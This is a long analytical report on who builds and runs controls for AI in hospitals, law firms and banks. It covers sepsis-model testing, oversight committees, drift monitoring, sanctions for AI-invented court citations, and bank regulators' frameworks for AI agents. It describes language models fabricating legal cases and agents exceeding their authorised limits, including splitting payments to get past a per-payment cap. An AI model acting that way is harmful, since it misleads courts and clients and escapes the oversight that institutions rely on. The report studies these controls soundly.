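Michigan could find the problem because it had its own records of what doctors ordered, when they ordered it, and which patients had sepsis. Epic kept the formula private, so outsiders could judge the model only by its scores for their own patients. One hospital's result was also a poor guide to another's. Results from outside tests of the first version ranged from 47% to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic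 sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with multiple conditions.

But Epic could have found the leak itself. It had dated sepsis by doctors' actions, so it must have known when they acted, and it could have tested the model on data from the hours before. A hospital needs its own data to learn how well a tool works on its patients, but a vendor can catch a design flaw by running the right test.

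Epic disputed that its model was useless. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a spokesperson cited hospitals where the model had cut the odds of dying from sepsis by 44% and sped up antibiotics by about 40 minutes. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* describes a trial in which one hospital team randomly assigned about 600 patients to standard sepsis care, with or without Epic's warnings. Pharmacists received the warnings, patients got antibiotics sooner, and after five months the team thought it would be unethical to withhold the system from anyone in the emergency department. The team was describing its own project, but its result is compatible with Michigan's, because a weak predictor can still help if the hospital sends the alert to someone who will act on it. This team had decided locally who would get the alerts.

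### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes company documents that advise hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Epic also adopted a more common definition of when sepsis starts and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. These changes closely match the published criticisms, which probably influenced them.

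Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four health systems: Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory in Georgia and MetroHealth in Ohio. Each had first tuned it on its own past patients. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
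| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Area under the curve | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory would have sent its staff many more alerts with Michigan's threshold of 14. The new version beat the old one at every site and did only slightly worse when the researchers counted just the time before clinicians had recognised sepsis. But most alerts were still false, and Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count is missing. At Michigan, this rule excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

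The study did not test the untuned model, so it is unclear how much the local tuning helped. It also used data collected after the alerts had started, and the alerts may have prompted some of the orders used to identify sepsis, although sepsis rates did not change.

Epic wrote the tuning mechanism, and each hospital supplied its records, chose a threshold and decided who would respond. The four systems also pooled evidence without the vendor. Each ran the same analysis on its own patients and shared only the results, so no patient data left any site. A group of small hospitals could do this too, if someone wrote the analysis for them.

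### Duke's checkpoints, step by step

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, reviews both the tools it buys and the tools it develops through a programme called ABCDS (Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support) Oversight. For example, a team that wants to buy software to predict which patients will get worse overnight first registers it with a committee.

The team then tests the software on past patients. If the results are good enough, the software moves to what *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* calls silent evaluation. It runs on current patients, but the people treating them don't see the output, so the team can compare each prediction with what happened without the prediction affecting care. A silent trial of Epic's first sepsis model could have revealed the leak, but only if the team had compared the time of each alert with the time of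 the first antibiotic order.

Before anyone uses the tool in patient care, the committee reviews its readiness. Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists evidence the team might supply, including a training plan, screenshots, and a fact sheet for users. The team also has to document changes to the tool's inputs, recommended thresholds or the decisions it supports. The committee may ask for approval from a research ethics board. The tool then goes through a limited demonstration before general use, and the committee keeps monitoring it.

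Little of this was new by itself. Statisticians have long tested models on past data, software engineers often run new code alongside old code without acting on its output, and ethics boards have reviewed medical research for decades. Duke's contribution was to put these steps in order, give a committee the power to stop a tool at each one, and include purchased tools. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* reports that the committee and three subcommittees were overseeing 52 algorithms when the team published its account in 2022.

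A committee that meets every few weeks would probably also be slow to notice gradual changes in a tool's performance. *AEGIS*, which proposes an automated alternative, classes Duke's monitoring as periodic human review and says that the framework does not specify how to detect such changes, though the paper's comparison is meant to favour its own system.

It's hard to say how many hospitals have copied Duke. The first checkpoint in the Coalition for Health AI's *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024) is called "Readiness for Real-World", much like Duke's. Michael Pencina, who co-chaired Duke's committee, also helped found the Coalition, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. Duke's ideas may well have reached the checklist through him, but the similar wording doesn't prove it.

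### Stanford's review and its own chatbot

Stanford Health Care requires a review called FURM (Fair, Useful and Reliable Models) before it adopts any AI tool. Data scientists at Stanford's medical school created it and consider three parts new: simulations of how useful a tool would be in practice, projections of whether the hospital could afford to keep it running, and an ethical review procedure. HEAL-AI's *Our Process* explains that the ethics team interviews the people involved and looks for places where developers, clinicians and patients expect different things.

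The simulations account for whether a hospital can act on a tool's predictions, which an accuracy figure does not measure. A tool may identify the right patients when the hospital has too few nurses to visit them, and better predictions will not help then. Only the hospital knows how many nurses it has, but a vendor could supply the simulation and let each hospital enter its own staffing, so even this method might not need to stay local. Stanford Health Care's *Our Commitment to Using AI Safely, Responsibly, and Equitably* says that FURM is available to other health systems but does not say how many use it.

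Stanford has also built software for silent trials. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes running 12 models inside the live record system. When a doctor clicked to order a laboratory test, a model predicted the result without showing it. Accuracy on live patients differed from earlier estimates from past records, which is a good reason to run such trials.

The hospital also learned from watching its staff use AI. In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, says the hospital set up a secure chatbot after ChatGPT came out so that staff could experiment without exposing patient data. It studied what they used it for, then built ChatEHR, which answers questions about a patient's record. When staff kept asking for the same thing, Stanford automated that task. It now monitors whether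 its tools run properly, how well the models perform and how they affect the hospital's work.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this kind of learning, and Stanford did it without waiting for a vendor. But Stanford employs data scientists who can build a chatbot, so it is closer to ICI, the chemical company that invented HAZOP, than to a typical hospital.

### Checking what AI writes

A language model that drafts medical notes is harder to test than a model that predicts sepsis, because there are many acceptable notes and many ways to get one wrong. Researchers at Duke developed a framework called SCRIBE for evaluating AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note. Wang and Yang (2025), in *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications*, tried it on recordings of 40 real visits. The notes were clear and fluent, but weaker on factual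 accuracy and on recording new medications. This could be dangerous, because doctors may be less likely to check a note that reads well. Wang and Yang tested a scribe they had built themselves, so their results are weak evidence about commercial products, but other hospitals could still use the framework.

Duke also used a method it had developed itself to test a tool it had bought, Epic's software for drafting replies to patients' messages. Healthcare Innovation's *Duke Researchers Offer Frameworks for Evaluating Large-Language Models* reports that the replies did well on tone and readability but that some were incomplete.

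Little testing of scribes has been published. *Validating Digital Scribes* (Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues, 2026) reviews evaluations of scribes that use language models. A summary of the review, *Digital Scribe Validation Remains at an Early Stage*, counts 16 evaluations from 2020 to 2025, seven of which used synthetic or simulated conversations. Because hospitals such as Stanford already use scribes in ordinary care, many doctors probably rely on their own reading of each note.

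Showing where each claim came from can make that reading easier. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, which Duke built and runs. Like ChatEHR, Scout answers questions about one patient's record, and it links every claim to the data behind it. A doctor can check a surprising claim in seconds instead of searching the whole record. Duke adapted an existing idea, since search companies already put such links in their AI answers. The paper covers how people used Scout and does not reassess its accuracy, so it doesn't show whether doctors follow the links or whether the links help them catch errors.

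### Watching for drift

A tool that passes its first test can get worse as patients, treatments or record-keeping change, which engineers call drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for monitoring after release. The paper recommends separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for declines in performance. A hospital can spot a change in the data, such as older patients arriving, from the inputs alone. Measuring performance takes time because someone has to establish which patients had the condition.

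This puts small hospitals at a disadvantage. Suppose a sepsis alert caught 60% of cases when a hospital adopted it, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing if that falls to 50%. With the usual 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the rate has changed, it would need to review about 190 sepsis cases. MetroHealth had 1,850 cases in a little over a year of Wong and colleagues' study, so it could collect 190 in about six weeks. A hospital with 80 cases a year would need more than two years, and by then Epic might have changed the model again.

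*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends that developers track drift and system stability, and that the organisations adopting AI tools check safety in clinical workflows. It also warns that data held separately by each organisation may hinder this work.

Language models create a further problem, since one model may do dozens of jobs in the same hospital. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes that health systems monitor shared capabilities, such as summarising, instead of monitoring each use separately. If summaries got worse in the discharge office, a central team could check every other tool that summarises. The paper also recommends naming someone to find the cause of any decline, and having clinicians regularly do important tasks without AI to keep their skills. That practice would take up some of the time that AI saves hospitals.

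### How many hospitals test their tools

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals for *Health Affairs*. About 65% used predictive models, according to a University of Minnesota summary. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to test with local data if they had high profit margins, belonged to a larger system or developed their own models. Hospitals that used models from their record vendor were less likely to do so, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

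*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the next survey, which 2,080 hospitals answered (a 51% response rate). By then, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. The table shows what those hospitals said about testing it on their own data.

| Type of check | At least a few models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Independent hospitals, 2024 | Members of hospital systems, 2024 |
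|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 63% | 71% | 41% | 76% |
| Bias | 74% | 44% | 57% | 31% | 62% |
| Monitoring after adoption | 79% | Not asked | 58% | 38% | 62% |

The last two columns appear to count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models. Nong's figures also seem to use this stricter standard, so comparing 61% with 82% would overstate the one-year rise in accuracy testing. The like-for-like rise was from 63% to 71%.

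Belonging to a hospital system matters more than size in whether a hospital tests its models for accuracy. Among hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, 65% tested all or most of their models, compared with 74% of those with 400 or more. The gap between independent hospitals and system members is about four times as large. A small hospital in a system can probably rely on a central team, but an independent one needs its own statistician.

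In 2024, 15% of the surveyed hospitals answered "don't know" when asked about accuracy testing and 21% when asked about bias testing, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology. Nearly all the hospitals that didn't report testing seem to have given this answer. Hospitals also described their own testing, so a careful silent trial and a quick look at a vendor's report could both count as evaluation.

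About 66% of hospitals made a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating AI, and 74% made more than one group accountable. Such a committee is more than a formality if it sometimes rejects a tool, but published counts of these decisions are rare. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, a 2022 account from one large health system, lists ten deployments, two retirements and one tool that the committee decided not to deploy. The system retired the two tools because it no longer needed them, not because they had failed.

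These surveys cover predictive models, and there is less evidence on generative AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that hospitals with the most thorough evaluation practices tended to adopt it more cautiously. Those hospitals may have found problems that others missed, or they may be more careful in general.

### Guidance and regulators

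Outside bodies can spread the practices of hospitals like Duke to hospitals without data scientists. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* lists its main themes as risk-based management of tools, multidisciplinary governance teams, accountability, data protection, openness with patients and continuous monitoring. Duke and Stanford already do most of this. An independent hospital would learn what to set up but would still have to pay for the staff. If the Commission made the guidance a condition of accreditation, the effect could be similar to that of the anaesthesia standards in the 1980s.

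The FDA affects which controls go into the software itself. Since 2016, US law has exempted some decision-support software from medical device rules if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the reasons for its recommendations. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, the FDA's 2026 guidance emphasises that clinicians should be able to review those reasons independently instead of relying mainly on the software. Scout's links to the record would help with that, but a risk score from a private formula, without an explanation, would not. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of some medical AI.

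FDA guidance from 2025 lets makers of AI that counts as a medical device plan changes in advance if they describe how they will test each change and assess its effects. Makers then do more of the work of controlling updates, but the hospital still has to decide whether its own tests apply to the new version. This is harder when each hospital has tuned its own copy, because Epic's results at three sites aren't evidence about a fourth hospital's version.

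A 2024 rule from the US health department required companies with certified record software to tell hospitals how they developed and tested the predictive tools they supply. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping this requirement. Without that information, a hospital would have to learn more from its own tests, and Michigan's experience suggests that few could do so quickly. Another 2024 rule required hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that use factors such as race or sex. This rule gives hospitals a reason to test for bias but does not tell them how.

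### Who invented what

The hospital evidence supports the claim that deployers configure controls, because thresholds, staffing and the choice of who receives an alert all depended on facts that Epic did not have. It gives weaker support to the claim that deployers operate controls, since only 58% of hospitals using predictive AI monitored all or most of their models.

Hospital researchers have mainly invented tests and review procedures, such as the SCRIBE framework, Stanford's simulations, and the practice of counting only the scores that came before a doctor acted. Epic built most of the controls inside its own product, including the tuning mechanism. Duke and Stanford could build controls into software they wrote themselves, as with Scout and ChatEHR.

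Duke, Stanford and Michigan are universities as well as hospitals, so their methods could be credited to either deployers or academic research. Their staff are also more likely to publish than staff at ordinary hospitals, so the published record probably understates what ordinary hospitals have worked out.

Publishing a method does not guarantee that other hospitals will use it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a 2024 review of 25 frameworks for putting clinical AI into practice. Of these, 84% covered planning and 60% covered evaluation, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. The number of frameworks suggests that institutions often write their own instead of adopting an existing one, and the percentages suggest that they have paid the least attention to the period after deployment, when drift appears.

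Epic's update has spread further than any hospital's framework is known to have. By August 2025, three years after its release, 731 hospitals were using the second version of the sepsis model. But more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, which did worse at all four sites where Wong and colleagues compared them. Those organisations could run the same comparison on their own patients, but any independent hospitals among them are less likely than system members to have staff who could do it.

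## Law firms and banks: does accountability produce new methods?

Hospitals mostly decide for themselves how closely to test their AI tools. Lawyers and banks are more accountable when a tool goes wrong, because a judge can fine the lawyer who signed a filing and government examiners regularly review a bank's controls. If accountability leads people to invent better ways of preventing mistakes, these two industries should have some of the best methods. So far, it has mainly led lawyers to check AI output by hand. Banks have a more developed procedure for testing models, but they and their regulators built it before language models existed, and it does not formally cover AI agents.

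### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes cite court cases that do not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for filing a brief that cited at least six cases ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers handed over copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

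Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions like this one. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. That is about five new entries a day, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

The database counts decisions in which a court dealt with invented material, so it includes warnings as well as punishments. Of the 1,492 American entries, Vaquill AI counted 885 in which people represented themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. Courts imposed a professional sanction, such as a suspension, in 116 of the lawyers' cases and ordered a payment in 158. The median payment was $3,000.

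Penalties vary a lot. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. The largest American payment in the database is about $110,000. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing people before it for two years.

The American entries that involve lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in a little over nine months of 2026. Publicity about the fines did not stop the problem. It is harder to say whether the fines reduced it, because lawyers now use AI far more, judges look harder for its mistakes, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right.

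*Flycatcher*, a trademark dispute in New York, is one of the most useful cases for thinking about control methods. The defendant's lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never looked up the citations himself. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. After he filed false citations three times, the judge entered judgment against his client and later ordered about $39,000 in fees and costs. Three checks catch few more mistakes than one if they all tend to miss the same ones. Looking a case up in a court database is a better check because the database does not depend on a language model's memory.

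Personal accountability can also give people a reason to hide mistakes. Vaquill AI describes a Colorado lawyer who found the invented cases before a hearing, did not tell the court and falsely blamed an intern. In Oregon, lawyers deleted fake cases but left in the legal claims those cases were supposed to support. American appeals courts have tried to encourage honesty by telling lawyers that more openness would probably have reduced their punishment. Concealment matters for invention because a firm that hides a mistake cannot easily teach others how to prevent it. Aviation has partly addressed this problem with a confidential system through which American pilots have reported their mistakes to NASA since 1976.

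### What lawyers have to do

The American Bar Association writes model rules of conduct that most states adopt in some form. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies them to generative AI. Lawyers must understand the tools well enough to use them competently, protect clients' information, be honest with courts and charge reasonable fees. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Managers must set clear policies on AI and supervise the people who use it.

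The opinion doesn't specify how lawyers should check AI output. How much they should verify depends on the tool and the task, so each firm has to decide how to check a contract summary or a list of cases. If the deployer view is right, we would expect law firms to invent many new methods, since lawyers have a duty to check and can choose how.

Courts have since become more specific, mostly about citations. According to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over 'numerous' errors in submissions* (2026), the European judges said the lawyer should have checked every AI-generated reference and argument against an authoritative source, such as the court's own database. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. But the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana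 and Mississippi considered a certification rule for AI and rejected it. England's High Court said in 2025 that managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure their lawyers comply.

Buying a specialist tool does not remove the duty. In a 2026 case, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a legal assistant from the publisher Thomson Reuters, and the appeals court said the risk remained even with tools from trusted providers. Most entries in Charlotin's database do not name the tool. Of the 117 cases involving American lawyers that do, Vaquill AI counted about 57 that mention ChatGPT or a GPT model and 30 to 40 that mention products sold to lawyers. These counts depend on how many lawyers use each tool, so they don't show which tools make the most mistakes.

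### What law firms have built

Some firms began by restricting AI. In early 2025 the British firm Hill Dickinson blocked general access to several AI tools after staff visited ChatGPT more than 32,000 times in a week, and asked them to apply for access. Others added checks after a mistake. Latham & Watkins, which was defending Anthropic in a copyright case, used Claude to format a reference and filed it with the wrong title and authors. Its lawyers had checked the citations by hand and missed the error, so the firm added more levels of review.

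These are sensible precautions, but lawyers were checking each other's citations long before AI. They were accountable for relying on overruled cases, but their best-known checking tool came from a publisher. In 1873 Frank Shepard, who worked in legal publishing in Illinois, began selling lists of the later decisions that had cited each case, so that lawyers could tell whether a judgment was still good law. American lawyers still call this step "Shepardizing".

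Law firms have contributed more to testing. In 2023 the London firm Linklaters published a benchmark for English law, with 50 questions from ten areas of practice, each hard enough to need a specialist with about two years' experience. The firm's senior lawyers marked every answer out of ten, giving up to five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. The best model in the first round scored 4.4. In early 2025 OpenAI's o1 scored 6.4, and Linklaters concluded that a model might produce a useful first draft if an expert supervised it. Both models are now out of date, but another firm could reuse the design, and the separate marks for citations cover a kind of error that courts punish. The benchmark only tests answers to questions, so it would not show whether an agent stays inside the right client's files.

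Vendors also write tests. Harvey created BigLaw Bench in 2024, using tasks modelled on lawyers' billable work. Thomson Reuters said the same year that its own testing found Westlaw's AI research tool about 90% accurate on the kinds of question its customers ask. A Stanford-led study found that legal research tools, including Westlaw's, gave false or wrongly supported answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions, which included difficult ones and some with false premises. Both results could be right because the questions differed, so a firm that handles unusual cases should test a tool on its own questions.

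In 2025, the company Vals AI published a joint test of legal AI tools. Law firms including Reed Smith supplied questions and reference answers, vendors including Harvey and Thomson Reuters submitted their tools, and Vals compared the results with the work of human lawyers. The firms contributed legal expertise, but an outside company ran the test. Vendors could withdraw, so the results may make the remaining products look better than they are.

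Permissions show a similar division. Law firms worked out ethical walls to control lawyers, and vendors write the software that applies them to agents.

A few large firms have moved closer to inventing new methods. In 2025 A&O Shearman and Harvey announced that they had jointly built agents for work such as antitrust filings and loan reviews, and that the firm would share the revenue when Harvey sold them to others. This arrangement avoids one of the problems Bresnahan and Trajtenberg identified, because the firm earns money when its competitors use the agents. The agents are mainly meant to do legal work, so the partnership is only indirect evidence about control methods, though the firm's lawyers could build their own review steps into them.

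The economics help explain why most firms do less. Suppose checking the 30 citations in a brief takes two hours and costs $500. If the only risk were a $3,000 fine, the check would be worth paying for when the chance of a fine was above one in six. If a mistake would cost $100,000 in fees, lost clients and damage to the case, the threshold would fall to one in 200. The larger losses are a good reason to check, but whether to invent a cheaper check depends on how much it would save. A firm that files 1,000 briefs a year would spend $500,000 on checking and could save $250,000 with software that halved the work. A vendor with 100 such customers could save them $25 million, and would have much more to spend on building the software.

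Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, PelAIkan, drawing on his database. He had seen more than a thousand failures, far more than any one firm would see. The easiest part to automate is checking whether a case exists and contains the quoted words, while judging whether it supports the argument is harder. Some of the European lawyer's citations were to real judgments that plainly contradicted her argument, and a simple lookup would have passed them.

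### How banks check their models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what an investment is worth and which payments look like fraud. A bad model can lose a bank a lot of money before anyone notices. American regulators call this model risk, and the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, set out how banks should manage it. A bank that bought a model to predict loan repayment would have gone through roughly these steps.

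First, the bank adds the model to an **inventory** of the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired. A bank can't check a model it has forgotten about, and it may need to find all the models that rely on the same data.

The next step is **independent validation**, in which people who did not build the model and will not use it examine its design, data and assumptions. This applies to purchased models too. For a credit model, they might check whether its developers tested it only in years when the economy was growing, and compare its estimates with another model's.

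Validation is useful only if someone can act on it, so SR 11-7 calls for **effective challenge**, meaning criticism from informed people who can get the model changed. They need an incentive to find problems, the competence to recognise them and enough influence to be heard. An analyst whose manager can ignore the flaws they find does not provide effective challenge.

Once the model is in use, the bank keeps **monitoring** it and compares its predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers, or about 200, will default. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, chance would rarely move the number by more than about 30. If 260 default, the bank has to find out why. The model might be wrong, or a recession might have hit many borrowers at once. SR 11-7 called for banks to review every model at least once a year, and more often if necessary.

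Much of this resembles Duke's checkpoints for hospital algorithms. SR 11-7 is eleven years older than Duke's published account and gives more attention to whether the critics have any power. The accountable firms and their supervisors developed the method together. Regulators wrote the guidance, drawing on what they had seen in banks, and bank staff had to turn it into working tests.

### The 2026 revision and AI agents

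Regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps its main ideas but leaves more to each bank. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies said banks should use their existing risk practices to decide how to control such systems.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also announced plans to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. The documents differ in important ways:

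| | SR 11-7, 2011 | Revised guidance, April 2026 | OCC examiner framework, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models that produce numerical estimates | Complex models of that kind, excluding generative and agentic AI | Mainly generative and agentic AI |
| Banks covered | All that the agencies supervised, according to size and model use | Mostly those with over $30 billion in assets | Banks that the OCC supervises |
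| Timing of reviews | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how it changes | One-off validation may not be enough |
| Who validates | Generally staff with no stake in the result | Rigour matters more than where the reviewers sit in the organisation | Independence can vary with the use |
| Status | Supervisory guidance | Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it | No new requirements |

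The OCC framework links the strength of controls to the possible consequences of a failure, so a simple program that can start payments may need tighter limits than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the framework's four illustrative tiers. The lowest covers tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, and the highest covers systems that act with significant autonomy and could affect customers or money.

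The framework distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a person "on the loop", who watches and can step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that a bank may choose between them based on how easily it could reverse the action and how many actions there are. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that overseers also need enough information and the practical ability to intervene. Passi and Singh reached a similar conclusion from observing biologists.

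Some of the OCC's suggestions are more specific. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that a bank might state an agent's limits in testable terms and record each use in an inventory with an owner and a list of permissions. If the agent acts outside its approved purpose, the bank may treat this as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. This rule is useful because a correct refund issued without authority is evidence that the agent's limits don't work, and the next refund may be wrong.

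### What banks do with agents

Less is public about what banks do. BNY, a large American bank, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that its "digital employees" had their own logins and human managers. Each copy of an agent worked within one team, so no copy could see information from across the bank. This is BNY's own account, and it does not show how often the managers caught mistakes. But the arrangement goes further than a standard setting in a purchased product, because it gives the bank a familiar way to see what each agent did and whom to ask about it.

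Bank examiners are privately collecting more of this information. In June 2026 they were asking banks about "kill switches", outside vendors and human oversight, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. They were trying to understand the industry's practices and were not yet telling banks which methods to use. By October they were also asking how banks limit AI agents, approve and audit their decisions, and shut them down. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) quotes a security consultant who thinks banks are often adopting AI faster than they can put controls in place.

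Payment limits are an example of what banks could contribute. Banks have long restricted how much each employee can approve, and they often require one person to enter a payment and another to release it. Suppose a bank lets an agent make payments of up to $10,000 without approval. The agent could still send $5 million in 500 payments, so the bank would also need limits on the total per day and per recipient. Bank staff already look for customers who split up transactions to avoid reporting rules, so they would quickly see this gap. Applying the same idea to agents would be a useful adaptation, even if a vendor wrote the software.

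### Does accountability lead to invention?

People who have to answer for a mistake have more reason to prevent it, but accountability also makes the safest-looking choice attractive. A manager who bans a tool is less likely to get into trouble than one who tries an untested way of supervising it, even if the second approach would teach the firm more. A ban can also give a firm time to build something better. JPMorgan, for example, restricted ChatGPT in 2023, then gave staff access to outside models through its own internal system the following year.

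Banks will run fewer AI trials if examiners treat every failed trial as bad management. Regulators seem aware of this problem. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has asked how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments.

Strong accountability doesn't even guarantee that firms will use known methods. In August 2012, a faulty software update at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent millions of unintended orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight was trading with its own money, so it had a strong incentive to prevent this. Regulators already required brokers to have automatic limits on their orders, and they found that Knight's were inadequate. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market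 opened, and nobody acted on them.

Whether accountability produces new methods seems to depend on what people have to answer for. Lawyers mostly face judges after a bad filing, and have responded by checking their filings. Bank examiners ask how a bank tests its models whether or not anything has gone wrong, so banks must be able to explain their process. In a 1999 review of psychological research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability was most likely to make people think carefully when they expected to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience, rather than justify a particular outcome. Those experiments were about individual judgments, so they are only suggestive about whether firms invent things, but they fit the fact that banks ended up with a more systematic method than lawyers.

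The April revision may provide a better test. If banks validated their models because examiners expected it, some will now review them less often or give validators less independence. If banks found validation useful in itself, little should change. Comparing banks just above and just below $30 billion in assets would help, though smaller banks already faced looser expectations before the revision.

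Defenders of the deployer view can rightly reply that procedures are control methods too, so it is unfair to look only for new software. HAZOP was a procedure, and it helped engineers find dangers that better equipment alone would not have revealed. Independent validation can likewise catch a model that works as its developers intended but rests on a bad assumption. If procedures count, banking is one of the better examples of accountable organisations helping to develop a control method.

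Procedures can count as new methods, but only if they give other firms something they lacked. A marking scheme for legal AI or a way of assigning agents to managers might qualify, while a rule that lawyers must check all citations does not. By that standard, law firms have produced some useful tests and banks have produced a strong review process, but most of what either industry does with AI is still configuration, purchased tools and older checks.

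Banks may have invented more control methods than outsiders can see. American law treats much of what passes between a bank and its examiners as confidential, so a bank that finds a clever way to stop a rogue agent might describe it in detail only to the OCC. Examiners, who visit many banks, could then put the general idea into their guidance without naming the bank, and other banks would think the regulator came up with it.

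## Research and production practice: who publishes and who uses what?

Evidence from hospitals, law firms and banks depends on what those organisations choose to make public. Other researchers have looked across industries by counting published papers, interviewing teams that run AI agents, testing controls on several models, or collecting what agent makers disclose. They found that labs publish influential safety research but little about particular industries, and that teams using agents mostly write their own code around a lab's model and let the agent take only a few steps at a time. None of them traced control methods to their inventors, so their results are more useful for working out who configures the methods than who invented them.

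### Counting safety papers

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used a language model to help identify the 1,178 papers about safety and reliability, of which 795 came from the universities and 383 from the companies.

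The companies wrote fewer papers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. This supports the view that frontier labs will develop control methods. However, citations only measure influence on other researchers, and a hospital that copied a lab's monitoring method would probably never cite the paper.

Most of the companies' safety research was about training models to behave well and testing them before release. Strauss and colleagues had language models estimate what share of the testing papers dealt substantively with systems already in use, and the estimates ranged from 15% to 35%. They then searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words linked to risky uses, such as "hospital", "financial" and "misinformation". Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched.

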